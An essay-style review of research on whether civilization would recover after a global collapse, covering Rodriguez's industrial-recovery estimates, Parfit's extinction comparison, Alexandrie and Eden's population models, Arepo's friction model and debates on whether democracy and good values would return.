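We can't tell from one case which of these accounts is right. Suppose that a farming society has the same small chance of industrializing every year, and that our ancestors took about 10,000 years. They would have had a 5% chance of taking at least that long if the average wait were 3,300 years, and a 5% chance of industrializing that soon if it were 195,000 years. Any average between those two fits history reasonably well. There is also a selection effect, because people in an industrial society will always find an industrial revolution in their past.

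### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez nevertheless estimated how long industry would take to return. She assumed that survivors had gone back to hunting and gathering, and that farming would return quickly. Her best guess for the average wait until industry, if history were rerun, was 10,000 years. Her pessimistic estimate was 90,000 years, assuming that Britain industrialized unusually early. She then estimated how much faster or slower industry would develop after a collapse.

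| Factor | Effect on speed | Her reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times | Less easy fuel, but scrap to use and machines to copy |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times | Some books and artefacts survive |
| Population | 1.1 to 3 times | Hygiene and simple medicine let numbers grow faster |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times | Laws, norms and the scientific method can outlast buildings |
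| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times | Some groups might reject it, but not all of them for good |

Multiplying these factors gives a speed-up of about 3 to 90 times. That shortens the best guess to 100 to 3,700 years and the pessimistic one to 1,000 to 33,000 years.

She then asked whether natural causes, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would wipe people out first. She doesn't state a formula, but her results fit

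*P* = 1 / (1 + *eT*),

where *P* is the probability of recovery, *T* is the average wait in years and *e* is the yearly chance of natural extinction. This reconstruction is the earlier formula *r* / (*r* + *e*) with *r* set to 1/*T*. Her values for *e* come from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who in 2019 used the time humans have already survived to limit how high the natural risk could be. They concluded that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the whole genus *Homo* suggests that it is below 1 in 870,000.

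| Case | Average wait | *P* if *e* is 1 in 14,000 | *P* if *e* is 1 in 87,000 | *P* if *e* is 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no speed-up | 10,000 years | 58% | 90% | 99% |
| Best guess, smallest speed-up | 3,300 years | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Pessimistic guess, smallest speed-up | 30,000 years | 32% | 74% | 97% |
| The same, without the institutions factor | 165,000 years | 8% | 34% | 84% |

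The first three rows reproduce her results for the highest and lowest risks, if she rounded the smallest speed-up to 3. The middle column and the last row use the same formula for cases she did not report. Her headline range, 97% to 99.99%, uses only the lowest extinction risk. That risk is based on the survival of our genus, but every other species in it has died out, so the middle column may be a fairer cautious choice.

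The institutions factor shortens the wait more than any other, and it has the least evidence behind it. Rodriguez calls it very speculative. She points out that modern Western governments still resemble early Roman ones, and that medieval Europe would have advanced much faster with the scientific method. But both examples come from societies with writing and cities, and it is hard to see how property law or open markets would survive among the hunter-gatherers she imagines. On the other hand, her slowest cases combine the worst value of every factor, which is unlikely unless the factors fail together.

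The formula also assumes that recovery is always possible. If there were, to use an invented figure, a 10% chance that nobody could industrialize without easy coal, the 97% would drop to 87%, however long people survived. The formula also leaves out war and engineered disease. It doesn't consider what happens after industry returns, whereas the forum author Arepo has modelled civilizations that collapse again.

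When Rodriguez published the draft, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong and wrote that she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely than the estimate suggests. Her main reason was climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

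Halstead (2022) argues in *Climate change & longtermism* that even extreme warming would not destroy global agriculture. MacAskill, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), likewise expects richer countries to adapt and frozen land in the far north to become usable. New farmland would help survivors of a collapse too, but they would not have a rich country's irrigation, plant breeding or trade. Warming is therefore a greater worry for them than for a world that had not collapsed.

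Several commenters thought her original figures were too gloomy. One expected survivors to need about 200 years even if they started as hunter-gatherers. They would take a century to reach something like ancient Athens and another to rebuild industry from old machines and diagrams. The commenter expected rulers who knew that cannon and aircraft were possible to pay for the work. That forecast falls near the fast end of her best-guess range. The commenter treated invention as the slow part, but making things from a known design can also be slow. Long Now describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, and ended up with one that worked for thirty seconds.

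Another commenter feared that expensive fuel and minerals might prevent industry from ever returning, by keeping society in a Malthusian trap. In such a trap, extra food leads to more people, who eat the surplus and leave everyone as poor as before. If costly resources kept economic growth below population growth, a society might never have enough spare labour for industry. Rodriguez describes a related problem, in which farmers close to starvation won't risk a harvest on an untried method. She thinks surviving knowledge would protect people from this problem, because good eighteenth-century methods would let one farm worker feed five others. But those methods would free workers for mines and workshops only while food production kept ahead of population growth.

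## How much a catastrophe short of extinction matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second, though he thought most people would disagree. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so extinction would eliminate nearly all of humanity's potential history.

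With eight billion people alive, the 99% catastrophe kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills only 80 million more. Parfit ranks that last step as the greater loss because those 80 million could have had descendants, so his ranking depends on recovery. If the survivors have a probability *q* of regaining humanity's whole future and otherwise lose it, the 99% catastrophe loses an expected share 1 − *q* of that future, and killing the survivors as well loses the remaining *q*. If the future is vast, the deaths themselves barely affect the comparison, and Parfit's ranking holds only if *q* is more than a half. If *q* were 97%, the low end of Rodriguez's headline odds of regaining industry, the last 1% of deaths would be about 32 times as bad as the first 99%. At 60%, they would be only 1.5 times as bad.

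Parfit's view appears in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), which treats extinction as different in kind from a very large economic shock because it ends the whole future stream of welfare. Nick Beckstead was less sure that extinction and smaller catastrophes are so distinct. In a post for the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015), he explored whether a disaster that kills a large fraction of humanity might itself be an existential risk, which the formal definition leaves open.

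### Whether the missing people are ever replaced

The economists Alexandrie and Eden challenge Parfit's conclusion in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a 2025 collection edited by Greaves and colleagues. Alexandrie and Eden accept Parfit's ethical view that value rises with the number of good lives, whenever people live them, and they agree that most of those lives lie in the far future. But they doubt that population returns to its old path after a disaster, so by recovery they mean regaining population, not technology.

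One way to compare disasters is to ask what a donor's extra dollar would achieve. Suppose governments care only about people alive now and divide a fixed budget among several risks. They move money towards whatever saves the most present lives, until the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same expected number. Averting extinction saves ten times as many present lives as averting a disaster that kills 10% of people, so the last dollar spent on the smaller disaster must cut its probability by ten times as much.

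For a donor who counts future people equally, the smaller disaster is a tenth as bad as extinction if it would leave every later generation 10% smaller. But the donor's dollar reduces the probability of the smaller disaster by ten times as much as it would reduce the probability of extinction, so preventing either one is an equally good use of the money.

Let *u* be the share of present lives that would be lost in a disaster, *w* the share of all present and future lives that would be lost, and *d* the amount by which one more dollar lowers the disaster's probability. The governments' choices make *du* the same for every disaster, so the donor's dollar saves an amount, *dw*, that is proportional to *w*/*u*. Alexandrie and Eden call this the long-term value ratio. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is exactly 1, and extinction's size gives it no advantage. A disaster from which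 population soon recovers has a ratio close to 0. One that shrinks later generations by a larger share than it killed of the present one has a ratio above 1.

The method works only if governments spend something on every risk and spend it sensibly. If they neglect extinction because it has never happened, a donor could find cheaper ways to prevent it than the ratio implies. Alexandrie and Eden also set aside the possibility that governments would cut their own spending when donors stepped in.

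A disaster's score then depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden begin with disasters that kill people but leave everything else intact, as a pandemic might, and consider three accounts of fertility.

If social norms decide family size, survivors keep having as many children as before. For as long as those norms last, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population half as large as it would otherwise have been. Every disaster then scores 1, whatever its size.

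In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, becomes richer and can afford more children, so the population grows back to the old limit. The ratio is below 1, and it approaches 0 if most generations live after the recovery. Of the three models, only this one clearly supports Parfit. Even in this model, preventing the permanent loss of farmland would matter as much as preventing extinction, with a ratio of 1, because it would raise the population limit for every later generation.

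The Barro-Becker model, which economists often use to study modern fertility, has no fixed limit on land. Parents value both their own consumption and their children. When half the workers die, each survivor has twice as many machines to work with, so wages rise. Higher wages let parents afford more children, but parents also give up more pay when they take time off work to raise them. Alexandrie and Eden assume that each child takes up 16% of a parent's working time. With their numbers, the effect of higher income is larger after small disasters, and population partly recovers. After a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people, the effect of lost pay outweighs it, and the population loss grows over the generations.

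The ratio peaks at just under 2.4 for a disaster that kills about 35% of people. Taken literally, this means that losing a third of humanity would eventually leave the population more than 80% below its old level. Alexandrie and Eden warn against concluding more than that some disasters could have a ratio above 1. Their caution is wise, since the result depends on parents responding to wages in the same way for generations. The result would also change little about Parfit's own example, in which 99% of people die. No disaster can destroy more than the whole future, so the ratio in that case is at most 100/99, or about 1.01.

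Europe's population recovered within two centuries of the Black Death, which fits the Malthusian model. But most Europeans were farmers then, and since industrialization people have had fewer children as they have grown richer. Alexandrie and Eden think Malthusian limits could return if people with large families passed on their preference for having many children, or if AI-powered machines multiplied until they ran short of energy or land.

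A global collapse might also bring those limits back by turning the survivors into farmers. The population would then recover only to the size their farming could feed, which might be a tenth of today's. Growing beyond that would take industry, which might bring low birth rates back. *Population After a Catastrophe*, a report by a researcher at CEARCH, similarly concludes that low-fertility values would mostly survive a major catastrophe and that population would probably not return to its current level. If industry came back quickly, the population would level off far lower, leaving less time to find a way out of a final decline.

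### When the factories go too

Alexandrie and Eden imagine a nuclear war that kills half of humanity and destroys half of its capital, meaning machines, buildings and other things people have made. Each survivor has as much capital as before. They assume constant returns to scale, so half the workers with half the capital produce half the output, and wages don't change. Parents therefore have no economic reason to change the size of their families, and the population stays 50% lower for good, which gives the war a score of 1, the same as extinction.

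This argument doesn't rely on the uncertain numbers in the Barro-Becker model, but it does assume that land is unimportant. A war that halves the population leaves twice as much farmland per person unless it also ruins the soil. Alexandrie acknowledges in a summary of the chapter that all three models rule out recovery only if natural resources shrink in the same proportion as people and capital.

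Constant returns are also hard to believe in after a very large disaster. An economy that lost half of everything might still make half as many computers, but one that lost 99% couldn't run 1% of a chip factory and would lose many specialised trades altogether. Alexandrie and Eden leave out a related effect, that a smaller population may invent things more slowly. Both effects could make a huge disaster worse than their argument implies.

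To show that someone could buy a benefit of this kind, Alexandrie and Eden propose saving lives with malaria nets and giving each person saved an average share of the world's capital. For each person, the nets would cost about $5,000 and the capital about $40,000. If the population stayed proportionally larger forever and humanity could expect 10²⁴ future lives, each $100 would add about 275 billion lives. That is roughly 1,000 times what Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated for spending on biosecurity. The result holds only if parents follow the Barro-Becker model indefinitely, even if technology changes how people reproduce. Alexandrie and Eden don't want anyone to take it literally, and it is better evidence of how much a permanent effect can dominate such calculations than of how much good nets can do.

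A single measure can also reduce the risk of disasters of very different sizes. Better surveillance for new diseases, for example, makes a mild epidemic, a pandemic that kills a third of humanity and an extinction-level plague all less likely. Governments then have no separate budget for each, and the ratio for surveillance is an average over disasters of every size. Most epidemics kill far fewer than 13% of people, so they have a ratio below 1 in the Barro-Becker model and lower that average. Measures aimed at extinction also prevent small epidemics, which lowers their average in the same way. This overlap makes it harder to show that either kind of work is better.

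Alexandrie and Eden make a good case that we shouldn't assume without argument that the population would recover, but they haven't shown that it wouldn't. Their challenge is strongest if birth rates stay low, or if humanity is likely to die out before its population reaches any natural limit.

### A harder second attempt

The forum author Arepo argues in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025) that the return of people and industry is too modest a goal. Arepo changes Parfit's comparison to one between three outcomes: extinction within decades, survival on Earth for another 600 million years, and a civilization that spreads to other stars. The last would contain so many more lives that the gap between it and survival on Earth is much larger than the gap between survival on Earth and extinction.

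To get there, a civilization must pass through a time of perils, the period in which it can destroy itself and is not yet secure against doing so. Ours began around 1945 with nuclear weapons. If the risk of collapse is *r* each year and safety is *N* years away, the chance of getting through is

(1 − *r*)ᴺ.

A collapse would send humanity back to the start. Arepo thinks the next civilization would also progress more slowly, because its predecessor would have used up the best fuel and ore and scattered much of its metal. Friction, *f*, is the factor by which those losses lengthen the new civilization's time of perils. The delay compounds, since a civilization that takes longer also uses more resources before it reaches safety.

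Arepo's most optimistic figures are a risk of 0.1% a year and a time of perils lasting 120 years, of which 80 have passed. On these figures, today's civilization has a 96% chance of getting through the remaining 40 years. The next civilization would have to get through 120*f* years. If it is certain to arise and no other would follow it, the loss from a collapse is the following share of the loss from extinction.

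| Friction | Next time of perils | Next civilization's chance | Cost of collapse, as a share of extinction | The same, if a third civilization could also try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 years | 89% | 8% | 1% |
| 4 | 480 years | 62% | 36% | 32% |
| 16 | 1,920 years | 15% | 85% | 85% |

The fourth column compares one attempt by each civilization, and its formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − *r*)^(120*f* − 40). With no added friction, the exponent is 80, so the loss equals the risk of living through the past 80 years again. In the last column, friction multiplies again after a second collapse, and today's civilization gets the same later attempts. A third attempt helps a lot when friction is low, but when friction is 16, the third civilization would need more than 30,000 years to reach safety and would have almost no chance of doing so.

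These figures depend heavily on the yearly risk. If it were 0.3%, a collapse with friction of 4 would be 73% as bad as extinction instead of 36%. Arepo's highest figure for the yearly risk, 1.6%, comes from rough odds for the closest calls of the Cold War. At that rate, a collapse would be over 70% as bad as extinction even with no friction. If recovery were only 97% likely, the 8% in the table would rise to about 10%.

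Arepo admits that friction is hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. The values loosely follow estimates of how much energy different fuels return for the energy spent obtaining them. The 40 years left come from doubling Elon Musk's forecast for a colony on Mars, which Arepo acknowledges is not a rigorous method. Scrap left by the old civilization might make the second attempt easier, but Arepo expects it to matter little, especially if rebuilding takes more than a few centuries.

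The model's most doubtful assumption may be that the yearly risk stays the same when progress slows. If the danger comes mainly from new inventions, a civilization that develops four times as slowly might run a quarter of the risk each year. Its chance of getting through 480 years would then be 89%, the same as with no friction. But a nuclear arsenal is dangerous every year it exists, whether or not anyone is inventing anything. Friction therefore matters most if the main threat is from weapons that people already know how to build.

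Arepo also grants that the argument becomes irrelevant if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) arrives in not much more than a decade, causes extinction if it goes wrong, and solves humanity's other problems if it goes well. There would then be little time for any other catastrophe to happen first. The argument regains some relevance if AI might cause a collapse that people survive, or if a world with helpful AI still had nuclear weapons and rival states.

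### A recovered world with worse prospects

Arepo's model counts every civilization that reaches the stars as equally good, but even a civilization that recovers quickly could be worse than the one it replaced. Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, considers this a greater danger than failure to recover. In a comment on A Happier World's video, he explained that a recovered world's ethics and politics might be much worse for future progress than today's.

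Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* supports paying attention to such differences by arguing against "Maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the general good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The argument depends largely on whether different societies would come to share the same moral views, and on how much better the best futures are than acceptable ones. If all societies would end up with similar values, a bad start after a collapse would matter little.

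The philosopher Karim Jebari has asked how similar a second civilization would be to the first. One clue, as with farming, is how often something arose independently. Technology probably leaves less room for variety than politics does. For example, a society must be able to make good metal in quantity before it can build railways, but it can run them under a dictatorship or a parliament.

Beckstead and MacAskill both expect a catastrophe to make values and institutions worse on average. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, disputes their main reasons. One of these reasons is that a war might destroy the democracies. OscarD replies that Russia and China would be targets as well as the United States and Europe, and that the places most likely to escape a nuclear winter include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are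 unusually democratic. OscarD compiled this list of safer regions partly by asking language models, but it agrees with the climate studies that Rodriguez used.

MacAskill also thinks that today's world is more democratic than we should expect if history ran again. OscarD partly agrees, but thinks the number of surviving communities that are democratic matters less than whether the communities that rebuild industry and spread are democratic. Democracy may help economies grow, which would give democratic communities an advantage. Memories of democracy might also last for a century or two. An AI model's survey of 74 past civilizations suggested about four independent origins of democracy: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala in Mexico. OscarD treats this as weak evidence. Those societies were also small or agrarian, so we can learn little from them about who would industrialize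 first. If most of the world's factories survived under dictators, those rulers might trade with one another and shut democracies out.

The effect on people's values is just as unclear. MacAskill expects survivors to be less trusting, less impartial and less open to new moral ideas. OscarD replies that looters may do well for a few months, but over several years the communities that cooperate should survive better. Some moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, would probably outlast the collapse. Overall, OscarD expects values to be about as good as today's, but is very uncertain.

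Even a temporary decline could do lasting damage if it came at the wrong time. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, commented on OscarD's post that a recovering world might be more vulnerable to a permanent global totalitarian state. He added that it might also build artificial general intelligence while its values were still worse than ours, and the AI could then preserve those values. On this view, good values would have to return before anyone gained the power to fix the world's values permanently.

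Few people have tried to estimate how much such a catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-term potential. The commenter on Rodriguez's second study who feared a Malthusian trap also worried that survivors might be less trusting and that AI might lock in bad values. Taking these dangers together, the commenter thought the reduction would be on the order of 10%. This is a rough judgement that could easily mean 3% or 30%. At 10%, preventing these catastrophes would matter as much as preventing extinction if they were ten times as likely and equally hard to prevent.
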